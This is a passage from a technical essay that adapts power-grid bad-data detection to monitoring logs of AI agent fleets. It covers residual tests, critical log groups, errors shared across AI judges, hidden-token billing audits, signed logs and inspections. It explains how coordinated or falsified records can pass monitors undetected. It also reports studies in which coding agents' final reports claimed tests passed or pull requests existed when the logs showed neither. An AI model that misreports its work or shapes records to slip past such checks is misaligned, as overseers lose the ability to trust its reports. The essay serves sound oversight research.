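J is 53.3, above the limit of 9.49, and the bad count has by far the largest normalised residual. The residuals for A's and P's totals also exceed the threshold of 3, although both totals are correct, because the bad count lowers their estimated values. A monitor that discarded every log above the threshold would lose two correct logs.

### Removing or correcting one log at a time

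For this reason, operators deal with one reading at a time. Jovicic and Hug (2020), in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems*, describe the usual loop:

1. Estimate the state and calculate the normalised residuals.
2. Stop if the largest is below the threshold.
3. Otherwise remove or correct that reading, and return to the first step.

The correction subtracts an estimate of the error:

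corrected reading = z − (Rᵢᵢ/Ωᵢᵢ)r

The fraction equals 1/Sᵢᵢ, so the formula scales the residual up to make up for the part of the error that the estimate absorbed. For the gateway's count, Sᵢᵢ is 0.533, and −5.33/0.533 recovers the error of −10 exactly. The corrected reading is 60, and every residual is zero in the next round. With ordinary noise in the logs, the recovered error would have a standard error of about 1.4.

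*Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* favours correcting a bad reading over removing it where readings are scarce, because correction leaves the set of measurements intact. But the corrected reading is calculated from the other seven logs, so it adds no information. The monitor gets the same state either way, and in both cases it should raise the standard error of its A-to-P estimate from 0.68 to 0.94. A fleet monitor also has more time than a control room, so it could tell the gateway's operator that about 10,000 actions appear to be missing from one hour, and the operator could look for a lost batch of that size.

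The test can find smaller errors when the other logs overlap better. With all eight logs, an error in one of the gateway's counts has to reach about 4,100 actions to produce a normalised residual of 3, and an error in one of the totals has to reach about 4,400. With only five logs, an error in a total has to reach 6,000, and an error in the gateway's count can't produce a residual of 3, however large it is.

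Smaller errors can be detected over time. If a gateway misses 2,000 actions from A to P every hour, its normalised residual averages about −1.5, which is too small to stand out in any single hour. But if the other errors are independent from hour to hour, the average residual over a day would lie about seven standard deviations from zero.

### What the tests assume

The tests can mislead a monitor if H is wrong. If the fleet has a provider that the monitor doesn't know about, accurate logs will fail to fit. The tests also assume that errors are independent, but logs that share the same mistakes can agree and still be wrong.

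The test also assumes that the monitor knows each log's accuracy. If the eight logs' real standard error were 2,000 actions and the monitor assumed 1,000, J would be four times as large as it should be. Sound logs would then fail the chi-squared test in about two thirds of hours instead of one in twenty. A fleet monitor would have to estimate a log's accuracy from its past disagreements with other logs, but a log that has always been bad would then get a large standard error, and the test would accept its errors as normal.

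The number of false alarms grows with the size of the fleet. A sound log has a 0.27% chance of a normalised residual above 3 in size, so a monitor that checked 10,000 sound logs would get about 27 false alarms in each run. At one run an hour, that is about 650 a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run at about 5%, the monitor would have to raise the threshold to about 4.6, which would make it miss more real faults.

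These figures hold only if errors are normally distributed. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* cites measurements of GPS-synchronised grid devices whose errors had heavier tails, meaning that large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. If residuals followed a Laplace distribution, one of the distributions that fitted those measurements, 10,000 sound logs would produce about 144 false alarms instead of 27. Log errors probably have heavy tails too, because logs lose few records in most hours but many in an occasional outage.

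Finally, the theorem about the largest residual covers only a single fault, though it extends to several if they are far enough apart in the network not to affect one another's residuals. Even two faults can make the test fail if they are close together.

### Logs that no other log can check

The gateway's count in the five-log example is a critical measurement. Without it, the state is not observable, so its value can't be predicted from the other logs. Its Sᵢᵢ and residual are always zero, which makes its normalised residual zero divided by zero. In the sparsely monitored fleets described earlier, most of the gateway counts that complete the state would be critical. A monitor could therefore pass the observability test but be unable to check those counts for errors.

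*Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* extends the idea to groups of readings. In a critical pair, the state stays observable if either reading is lost, but not if both are. The test can detect a fault in such a pair but can't locate it, because the two normalised residuals always have the same size. In the five-log example, any two of the four totals form a critical pair, which is why all four had normalised residuals of the same size.

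Adding a gateway count of A to Q can break the tie. A's total should then equal the sum of the two gateway counts, and A's and B's totals together should equal the sum of the hosts' totals. An error in A's total would break both checks, but an error in any other log would break only one. The 8,000 extra actions would give A's total a normalised residual of 5.4, and the next largest would be 3.6. However, the two gateway counts would form a critical pair of their own.

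Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues note that no method is guaranteed to locate two faults in a critical group of four or fewer readings. They compare this to fitting a straight line to four points when two are wrong, since a line through any two of the points makes the other two look wrong. In general, a monitor can locate any k faults only if every possible change in the state would alter at least 2k + 1 logs. With all eight logs in the example fleet, an extra action from A to P alters three logs: A's total, P's total and the gateway's count. That is enough to locate any single fault, but locating any two would take at least five logs for each route.

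A monitor could look for these weak points in advance, since the search requires H but no readings. Finding the smallest critical group that contains a given meter is difficult in a large network. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* gives a fast approximation for grids, based on finding a minimum cut that splits the network in two. This method relies on a voltage law that doesn't apply to fleets, but the rule about a single route still limits the size of the group. The smallest critical group that contains a route's own count is no larger than the set of logs that include that route.

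### Logs with high leverage

Some readings are almost critical because they pull the estimate so strongly towards themselves that Sᵢᵢ is close to zero. Engineers call these high-leverage measurements. According to *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation*, typical causes include placing a meter at a bus with many lines and giving a meter a very large weight.

The survey from the previous section shows how this could happen in a fleet. Suppose the monitor has the four totals, the gateway's count from A to P, and a survey estimate of the same route with a standard error of 15,000 actions. The gateway's count is no longer critical, because the survey could replace it. But if the count is 10,000 too low and the survey is exactly right, the count's normalised residual is only −0.67. An error in the count would have to reach about 45,000 actions before the test detected it. Pseudo-measurements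 can restore observability, but they do very little to help a monitor catch errors in the real logs.

A fault in a heavily weighted log can still be detected if other accurate logs cover the same route. Suppose all eight logs are available and the gateway's count from A to P has a stated error of only 100 actions, and therefore a large weight. If the count is 10,000 too low, the estimate follows it so closely that the residual is −113 actions. A monitor that checked only the raw residual would miss the fault, but the normalised residual is −10.6, because the other logs predict the count to within about 940.

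### Two faults that make a sound log look bad

Errors in nearby readings can mask each other and leave a correct reading with the largest residual. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues illustrate this with seven points that should lie on a straight line. The last two are much too low and pull the fitted line down at that end. The fifth point, which is exactly right, has a normalised residual of 24.4, while the two bad points have 16.9 and 14.6. If the seventh point is left out, the sixth has the largest residual, 31.0, and the test correctly identifies it as bad.

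Engineers call two faults interacting if their residuals are strongly correlated, and conforming if the errors also agree with each other, for example by satisfying the same conservation law. Conforming faults are the classic example of faults that make the test fail, but Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which nonconforming faults could also make it fail. They also cite a separate analysis in which about 10% of the possible combinations of errors in two interacting readings caused the test to flag a sound reading.

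The same thing can happen in the example fleet. Suppose the gateway's counts are all correct, but A's and P's totals are each 10 too high, perhaps because both count retries that the gateway leaves out. The eight residuals are then the same as in the table above. The test therefore flags the gateway's correct count of 60 from A to P and changes it to 70, which is wrong but makes every residual zero.

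Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues designed a remedy for pairs of faults, the normalised deleted residual. It is the normalised residual that reading j would have if the operator removed reading i:

rᴺⱼ₍ᵢ₎ = (rⱼ − Ωᵢⱼrᵢ/Ωᵢᵢ) / √(Ωⱼⱼ − Ωᵢⱼ²/Ωᵢᵢ)

The formula uses only the original residuals and their covariance, so the software doesn't have to estimate the state again each time it removes a reading. When a reading has the largest normalised residual, the software searches for two nearby readings that could have caused it. If removing either one leaves the other with the largest residual, and that residual exceeds 3, the software flags both as bad.

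On a standard 30-bus network with eight bad readings, the usual test began by removing sound readings near bus 1 and badly distorted the estimate there. The new method removed exactly the eight bad ones, although it took 33.1 seconds instead of 12.6. In another trial, four readings around bus 30 were bad, and two of them had high leverage. The new method found all four, while the usual test removed six readings, only one of which was bad.

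The method assumes that no more than two faults interact, and it can't make up for missing redundancy. When the researchers removed some meters near bus 1, which put the bad readings there in a critical group, both methods discarded sound readings. The method wouldn't help with A's and P's totals either. Once the monitor removes A's total, P's total and the gateway's count form a critical pair, and their normalised residuals are equal in size.

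### Estimators that tolerate faults

Other methods try to limit the damage while they estimate the state. Kekatos and Giannakis (2012), in *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation*, add an unknown fault, oᵢ, to the equation for each reading. This gives more unknowns than readings, so they penalise faults to keep their number small. With every reading scaled to a standard error of 1, the estimator minimises

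½ Σ (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ − oᵢ)² + λ Σ |oᵢ|

The software can solve this by alternating between two steps. It estimates the state from the readings minus the suspected faults. It then sets each fault to zero if the remaining misfit is below λ, or to the misfit reduced by λ otherwise. This gives the same result as Huber's estimator, a standard statistical method that gives large misfits less influence than least squares does. λ is usually set to 1.34, which loses little accuracy when there are no faults.

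When the gateway in the example fleet reports 50 from A to P, this method, applied to the fleet's eight logs, assigns a fault only to the gateway's count. It estimates 58.8 for the route, compared with 55.3 from ordinary least squares and a true value of 60. It doesn't work when A's and P's totals are both too high, because one fault in the gateway's count explains the readings at a lower penalty than two faults in the totals.

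Kekatos and Giannakis compared the methods on a 14-bus network over 1,000 simulated runs, creating each fault by multiplying a reading by 1.2. The figures are the average distance between the estimated and true states:

| Method | No faults | Two faults | Three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.028 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Largest-normalised-residual test | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
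| Huber's estimator | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Least squares told which readings to ignore | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

Using either method gives most of the benefit. Huber's estimator was only slightly more accurate than the residual test, but on a 118-bus network without faults it took 3.2 milliseconds instead of 81. Kekatos and Giannakis also prove that if the estimator is limited to one fault, with no penalty on the fault's size, it picks the same reading as the residual test. The residual test therefore amounts to finding the best single-fault explanation.

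Aghamolki, Miao and Fan (2018), in *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification*, apply a similar penalty to the full alternating-current equations. On a three-bus network, their method found two conforming faults that the residual test missed. In two other cases, each with one faulty high-leverage reading, their method found the fault, but the residual test flagged a sound voltage meter. This is surprising. In a linear model, a single faulty reading should have the largest normalised residual unless noise interferes, and the voltage meter's own error was less than one standard deviation. The nonlinear equations or the choice of weights may have contributed. The penalty needs tuning. In another test, the method identified all the larger faults with λ at 1.34 but none with λ at 13.4.

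Hypothesis-testing methods start with a list of suspect readings, estimate all their errors together, and clear those with small errors. This handles interacting faults better than removing readings one at a time. But according to Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues, the list usually comes from the normalised residuals, so a well-masked fault may never be included. *Bad data identification in power system state estimation* describes a variant that builds the list by removing suspects until the remaining readings agree, then uses the estimated errors of the removed readings to identify which were bad.

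### Comparing an agent's account with other records

The closest work on AI agents matches individual records instead of totals. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) designed such a check at Oracle for agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. The agent records each step, including what it intended and which tools it called. Three separate programs record the requests sent to tool servers, the commands run in the shell, and changes to files. The agent can read the programs' records but can't alter them.

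After each session, another program looks for actions that appear in only one of the accounts and for differences in the recorded tools or inputs. It combines the results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its request specified Ashburn. They have not yet published measured scores, so it isn't clear how common such errors are.

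Matching individual events shows which action is missing or different, while comparing totals can miss the problem entirely. If an agent omits one action and invents another, the totals still agree. But two records of the same event form a critical pair, so a mismatch shows that one of them is wrong without showing which. Vispute and Kadam can attribute the mismatch to the agent only because they trust the separate programs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, makes a similar judgement when it suggests that tool calls present in the log files but absent from the session transcript may indicate that someone has tampered with the transcript.

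Records can also be consistent about an event but lack the detail needed to check it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that includes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. It proposes one measure for how many relevant actions a log covers and another for how many of the fields needed to reconstruct those actions are present. A residual test on the number of calls would not flag such a log, even if the agent had queried the wrong customer's data.

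*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) compares an agent's behaviour with the evidence it has. For each requirement of a task, the method infers from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating the requirement as settled. It then checks for support in the agent's reflections and tool inputs, and separately in what the tools returned. For example, if an agent moves on as though its tests had passed, and only its reflections support this, the method would label the discrepancy. Separating the two kinds of evidence is sensible because an agent's reflections are not an independent check on its actions.

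### How unreliable an agent's own report is

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how well coding agents' final reports match the logs of their tool calls. Their data covered 5,851 sessions from real software projects, with 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a model that saw only the report could reconstruct little of the log. Its list of action types scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the real one.

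A short report was not a useful warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. The share of actions mentioned also varied too much between sessions for a monitor to estimate the number of actions from the report.

Some reports made claims that the log did not support. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained no command to create one. When the agent departed further from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more and the log less. If a monitor uses the plan and the report as two readings of the same work, they can therefore agree with each other while both differ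 from what the agent did.

The attempt to check claims automatically was less successful. Simple rules that looked for a named file or command in the log settled about 45% of the claims, and an AI model judged most of the rest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then checked 99 of the claims by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these as supported, but the human reader accepted only 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the reader rejected and rejected only seven that the reader accepted, which suggests it was too inclined to accept the agent's claims. The sample was chosen to cover different verdicts, so these percentages don't measure how often agents' reports are wrong in general. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the checker's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims. A monitor that used this checker to calculate residuals would find too few discrepancies.

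### Auditing counts of hidden tokens

Research on checking providers' own counts is most advanced for billing. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers often charge for this text by the token (a short piece of text) without showing it. The customer sees only the answer and the bill, so the provider's count of hidden tokens is a critical measurement. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate this count. The provider can report more tokens than the model produced, or pad the reasoning with worthless text and count that too.

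One way to check the count is to predict it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes PALACE, a model that estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. The estimate is a pseudo-measurement, and the difference between it and the billed count is like a residual. Even a rough predictor might be useful over many requests. If its errors were typically 30% and independent, the average error over 10,000 requests would be about 0.3%, and an overcharge of 5% would be detectable. But the errors may not be independent. If the provider released a model that used more reasoning tokens, PALACE could underestimate the count for every request, and correct bills would look inflated.

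In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider calculates a numerical fingerprint for every hidden token and combines the fingerprints into a single code, which commits the provider to that set of tokens. A customer who suspects overcharging picks some blocks of reasoning and some tokens within them, and an independent auditor checks that the fingerprints of those tokens belong to the set. This makes it hard to report tokens that don't exist. To catch padding, small neural networks are used to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

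The best version of CoIn detected 94.7% of cases on average when the provider added three false tokens for every real one. It detected 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were forged. Sun and colleagues argue that providers have less incentive to cheat at such low rates, but 10% of a large company's bill could still be a lot of money. The neural networks also misclassified some honest reasoning. The error rate on clean samples was about 12% for the network that compared blocks with answers and about 17% for the one that compared tokens with blocks. These are not the full audit's overall false-alarm rates, because it can check further blocks before reaching a verdict.

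Combining many weak checks could again produce a strong one. If an audit flagged 12% of honest requests and 40% of padded ones, about 100 audits of the same provider would usually be enough to tell whether it was padding requests. But the auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate for that provider's models, and CoIn works only if the provider cooperates. *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that dishonest providers can evade both CoIn and PALACE, and concludes that stronger guarantees would require independently verifiable evidence of the computation.

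## Errors that agree with one another

Residual tests compare readings only with one another, so they miss errors that fit together. The formula r = Se shows which errors these are. Readings that fit some state exactly leave no residual, which means that SH = 0. If the errors have the form e = Hc, where c is a change in the state, then

r = SHc = 0 and x̂ = x + c

The readings are exactly what a fleet in the state x + c would have produced, so the estimator reports that state. Ordinary noise in the logs leaves the same residuals as it would without the error, so neither a larger c nor a different threshold makes the error easier to detect.

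Every set of errors splits into a part of this form, which shifts the estimate, and a remainder, which shows up in the residuals. The example fleet has eight logs and four unknowns, so its errors can vary in eight independent ways, four of which don't affect the residuals. Adding four logs would add four ways that do, without removing any of the hidden ones. The new logs would help only because each would have to be wrong by a matching amount for an error to stay hidden. A matching error is unlikely if the log's holder counts in a different way, but certain if the holder uses the same faulty method.

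### One classifier behind eight logs

Suppose the monitor is counting actions that change customer data, and every log holder uses the same AI classifier to recognise them. The classifier misses 20% of these actions, the same ones in every log. In thousands, the gateway then reports 48, 32, 24 and 56 for the four routes instead of 60, 40, 30 and 70. Providers A and B report 80 each instead of 100, and hosts P and Q report 72 and 88 instead of 90 and 110. Each total still equals the sum of its routes, so all eight residuals are zero.

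The logs would still agree if the miss rate differed between routes. If the classifier missed 10% of A's actions and 30% of B's, B would appear 22% less active than A even if the two were equally active.

A single accurate log would not correct the estimate. Suppose host P counts the changes directly in its database and correctly reports 90 thousand, while the other seven logs rely on the classifier. P's total has the largest normalised residual, 12.3, so the usual loop wrongly changes it to 72 thousand. If Q also counted directly, the test would reject Q's total and then P's. A person looking at the discrepancies might suspect one shared fault, because both hosts' totals are 25% higher than the other logs imply.

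### A gateway that mixes up its labels

The other example involves no classifier. The gateway identifies providers from tags set by customers, and some tags are out of date. As a result, it attributes 10 thousand of B's actions on P to A, and 10 thousand of A's actions on Q to B. Its counts, in thousands, are 70 for A on P, 30 for A on Q, 20 for B on P and 80 for B on Q, with errors of (+10, −10, −10, +10). The counts still add up to the correct total for every provider and host. The monitor therefore calculates that A is responsible for 78% of the actions on P, when the true share is 67%.

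The two mix-ups don't have to match exactly. If the gateway mislabelled 10 thousand actions on P and 8 thousand on Q, only the difference of 2 thousand would conflict with the totals, and no normalised residual would exceed 1.

A monitor should therefore count independent organisations and methods rather than logs, which it can do with the rank test. For each log, it lists the holder, the software that does the counting, and any classifier or set of labels behind the numbers. It then removes all the logs that share one of these and checks whether the rest still determine the state. If they do, an error confined to the removed logs can't go undetected. If they don't, the shared source is critical, just as a single measurement can be. In the example fleet, the monitor can lose any one provider or host and still determine the state. Without the gateway, it has only the four totals, which don't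 determine the split between routes, and without the shared classifier it has no logs left.

### Known correlation and shared bias

Errors that are only partly shared are easier to handle. The tests in the previous section treat errors as independent, so R, the table of variances, has zeros off the diagonal. If the errors of logs i and j tend to rise and fall together, the entry for that pair becomes ρσᵢσⱼ, where ρ is their correlation. The estimator then uses W = R⁻¹, which accounts for the accuracy of each log and the correlations between their errors.

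Suppose the gateway sends automated test calls in equal numbers down all four routes and counts them as actions, although they never reach the hosts. The monitor subtracts the average number, but the actual number per route varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 5,000. Each gateway count now has a standard error of about 5,100, and the four errors are almost perfectly correlated. An estimator that accounts for this correlation relies on the differences between the counts, where the shared error cancels, and takes the overall level from the totals. Its standard error for A to P is about 690 actions, compared with 680 if there were no test calls. An estimator that treated the four errors as independent would have an actual standard error of about 740 but would report it as 2,600.

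A constant bias doesn't cancel in this way. The covariance matrix describes how errors vary around their average, which the method assumes is zero. A classifier that misses 20% of actions every hour adds no variation for the matrix to describe. The monitor could treat an error of the form Hc as uncertain by giving c its own covariance, C. The covariance of the readings becomes R + HCHᵀ, but x̂ stays the same and C is added to its variance, so the margin of error is more realistic but the estimate is no better. If the miss rate were assumed to be between 10% and 30%, a reported count of 48 thousand from A to P would mean a true count of between 53 and 69 thousand.

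Some questions can still be answered correctly despite a shared bias. If the classifier misses 20% on every route, A's share of the actions on P is still 67%, and a doubling of traffic still appears as a doubling. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges that compare two versions of a product. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions rescales every difference by the same constant, but one that is more accurate on one version distorts the comparison, and collecting more samples doesn't remove the distortion.

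### How often different models make the same mistake

The obvious remedy is for each log holder to use a classifier from a different company. How much this helps depends on how often the models make different mistakes. Researchers have measured this mostly on exam questions and grading tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)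 found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models have the same flaw. It creates the same problem for a monitor whatever the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. For forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

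### What this does to a panel of AI judges

If n judges have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 2.5.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best judge alone was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1%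 of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel used five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. They also tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

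| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli: the same nine, better of two responses | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six commercial and five open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |

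The mixed panel has the most independent judges, but it is not always the most accurate. On one dataset, GPT, Claude and Grok were far more accurate than the open-weight models, and their majority vote was more accurate than the mixed panel's (93.3% to 91.5%). On another, where those three had little advantage over the open-weight models, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% to 68.0%). Adding weak judges for diversity can therefore make a panel less accurate.

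A low average correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a panel of judges with a shared weakness, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. However, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

Knowing how often each pair of judges fails together doesn't determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose three judges each get two of four cases wrong, and each pair has exactly one wrong case in common. If every pair shares the same case, all three judges fail on it, but if each pair shares a different case, the three never all fail on the same one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations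 predicted about 2%. A mistake in the answer key would also make all 67 look wrong, so the real gap could be smaller.

### Does a judge from another company help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same yes-or-no mistake. If they err at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

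p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two classifiers each miss 20% of the relevant actions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4% of actions, so the second will catch four fifths of what the first misses. With the correlation of 0.39 from Kohli's panel, both will miss the same 10% or so, and the second will catch only about half of what the first misses.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The first term of the formula, which depends on how accurate each judge is and not on how similar the two are,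 accounted for about half of the shared mistakes.

Their study also contains the closest counterpart in AI research to the blind spot of residual tests. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they have certainly shared a mistake, because one of the claims is false. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers cannot reveal how often two models share a mistake of that kind. When they read the models' yes-or-no answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes, depending on the dataset, and the rest looked like agreement on the correct answer.

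Changing the kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. The human grades may be part of the cause, since unstated grading conventions would make every automatic judge look wrong in the same places. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the judge it checked. Pairing a model that often withheld a verdict with one that did so less often seemed to help, although this rests on only six configurations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing models for their measured diversity removed about one in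 ten wrong answers under majority vote.

A monitor therefore has to measure shared errors on its own traffic, which requires some labels that don't come from a language model. This takes little work for common actions. If people checked 400 relevant actions that they had found without the classifier's help, they would see that it had missed about 80. The estimated miss rate would be 20%, give or take two percentage points, and the monitor could use it to correct all eight logs. Rare behaviour takes more work, because people might have to read hundreds of thousands of records to find 400 examples.

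### When a log holder misreports on purpose

A log holder may also have reasons to report false numbers. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that falsified grid data can pass the residual tests. The remedies all give the monitor information that the dishonest party doesn't control.

The most direct remedy is to protect some of the measurements, for example with secure meters and communication lines. If the protected measurements alone determine the state, any false state contradicts at least one of them and leaves a residual. This requires at least as many protected measurements as unknowns. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, studied a 14-bus network with 17 meters and 13 unknown angles. The operator would have to protect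 13 meters to rule out every undetectable falsification, but only three to rule out those involving fewer than three meters. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested control-room software on a 27-bus network. They concluded that adding sensors or securing some existing ones would make undetected falsification much harder.

The example fleet needs four protected logs that together pass the rank test. The four totals fail it, but any three of them plus one gateway count pass. A fleet with 1,000 routes would need 1,000 protected logs, which is unrealistic, but a monitor can protect the answer to a single question with far fewer. For example, if the totals from P and Q are trustworthy, so is the figure for the fleet's overall activity, whatever the providers and the gateway report.

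Protecting a log keeps others from altering its numbers but doesn't ensure that they are correct. An error in a protected log does more damage than one elsewhere because the monitor will accept it over the logs that contradict it.

### Records from the other side of the transaction

An agent's operator usually keeps the log of what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log that makes later changes detectable. The owner can then reconstruct what the agent did without trusting the agent or its operator. In the example fleet, P's receipts would give a count that A cannot edit.

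Figuera acknowledges that someone may suppress receipts, a service may collude with the operator, and services may see little reason to adopt the scheme. A missing receipt is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Receipts from two companies may also be less independent than they look. If P and Q buy the same logging software, one bug could affect both.

### Signed and tamper-evident logs

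A signature and a chain of hashes, as in He and Yu's design for telemetry, let a monitor detect later changes to a log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies the idea to agents' actions. It also regularly publishes to a public blockchain a short code that summarises the log, so that organisations in a dispute don't have to agree on a trusted record-keeper. In the developers' tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the codes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

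These guarantees apply to a record only after it has been written. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that once an attacker controls the machine, the system cannot guarantee that new entries are true, and they don't promise that every event reaches the recorder. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a similar system that adds a timestamp from a trusted authority, and states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In ten test scenarios, this system recorded every expected model call and tool call, but its completeness score across all the expected kinds of evidence, such as file and network activity, was only 65%.

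If every log holder in the example fleet signed its numbers, the shared classifier would still miss 20% of the actions, and every signature would be valid. Signatures are useful because they commit a holder to one version of events. If each holder had to sign and timestamp its hourly count before seeing anyone else's, it could not later change the count to match theirs. If an inspector later found a contradictory record, the holder could not deny what it had reported.

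### Audits and inspections

An auditor can also create traffic whose true count is known. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, studied how to guard against a dishonest central registry, which identifies agents and decides which of them may contact each other. They compared three defences:

| Defence | Speed compared with the unprotected registry |
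|---|---|
| Copies of the registry that must agree on every decision | about 1% |
| Auditing agents that send test requests and check the answers | about 85% |
| Software that examines the registry's network, machine and database logs | about 95% |

The first defence prevents false answers as long as enough of the copies are honest. The other two use far fewer resources but only detect misconduct, with a probability that depends on how often they check. Laws and colleagues also describe a hybrid that reserves the first defence for the most privileged agents.

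Test requests would also work for counts. An auditor could open an ordinary account with provider A, have an agent carry out 1,000 known actions on host P, and ask each log holder how many it recorded for that account. If the shared classifier misses 20% of such actions, each holder will report about 800, so the test exposes an innocent error that comparing the logs could not reveal. The test doesn't prove that the holders treat other customers' traffic the same way, especially if they can recognise the auditor's account.

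An inspector who visits the host can check real traffic. If 1% of the entries in P's log are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, provided the inspector can tell a false entry from a true one. But sampling the log will never find an action that P left out. To find omitted actions, the inspector has to start from the files that changed and look for matching log entries. The inspection still covers only the period and systems that the host makes available. If the inspector uses the same AI classifier to decide which changes matter, the inspection will miss the same 20% of actions that the logs miss.

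## When the assumed map of the fleet is wrong

All the tests so far assume that the measurement matrix H is correct. But H depends on a map of what is connected to what, and in a grid those connections change whenever a breaker opens or closes. If the map is out of date, which engineers call a topology error, accurate readings don't fit the equations and working meters look faulty.

### From switch positions to equations

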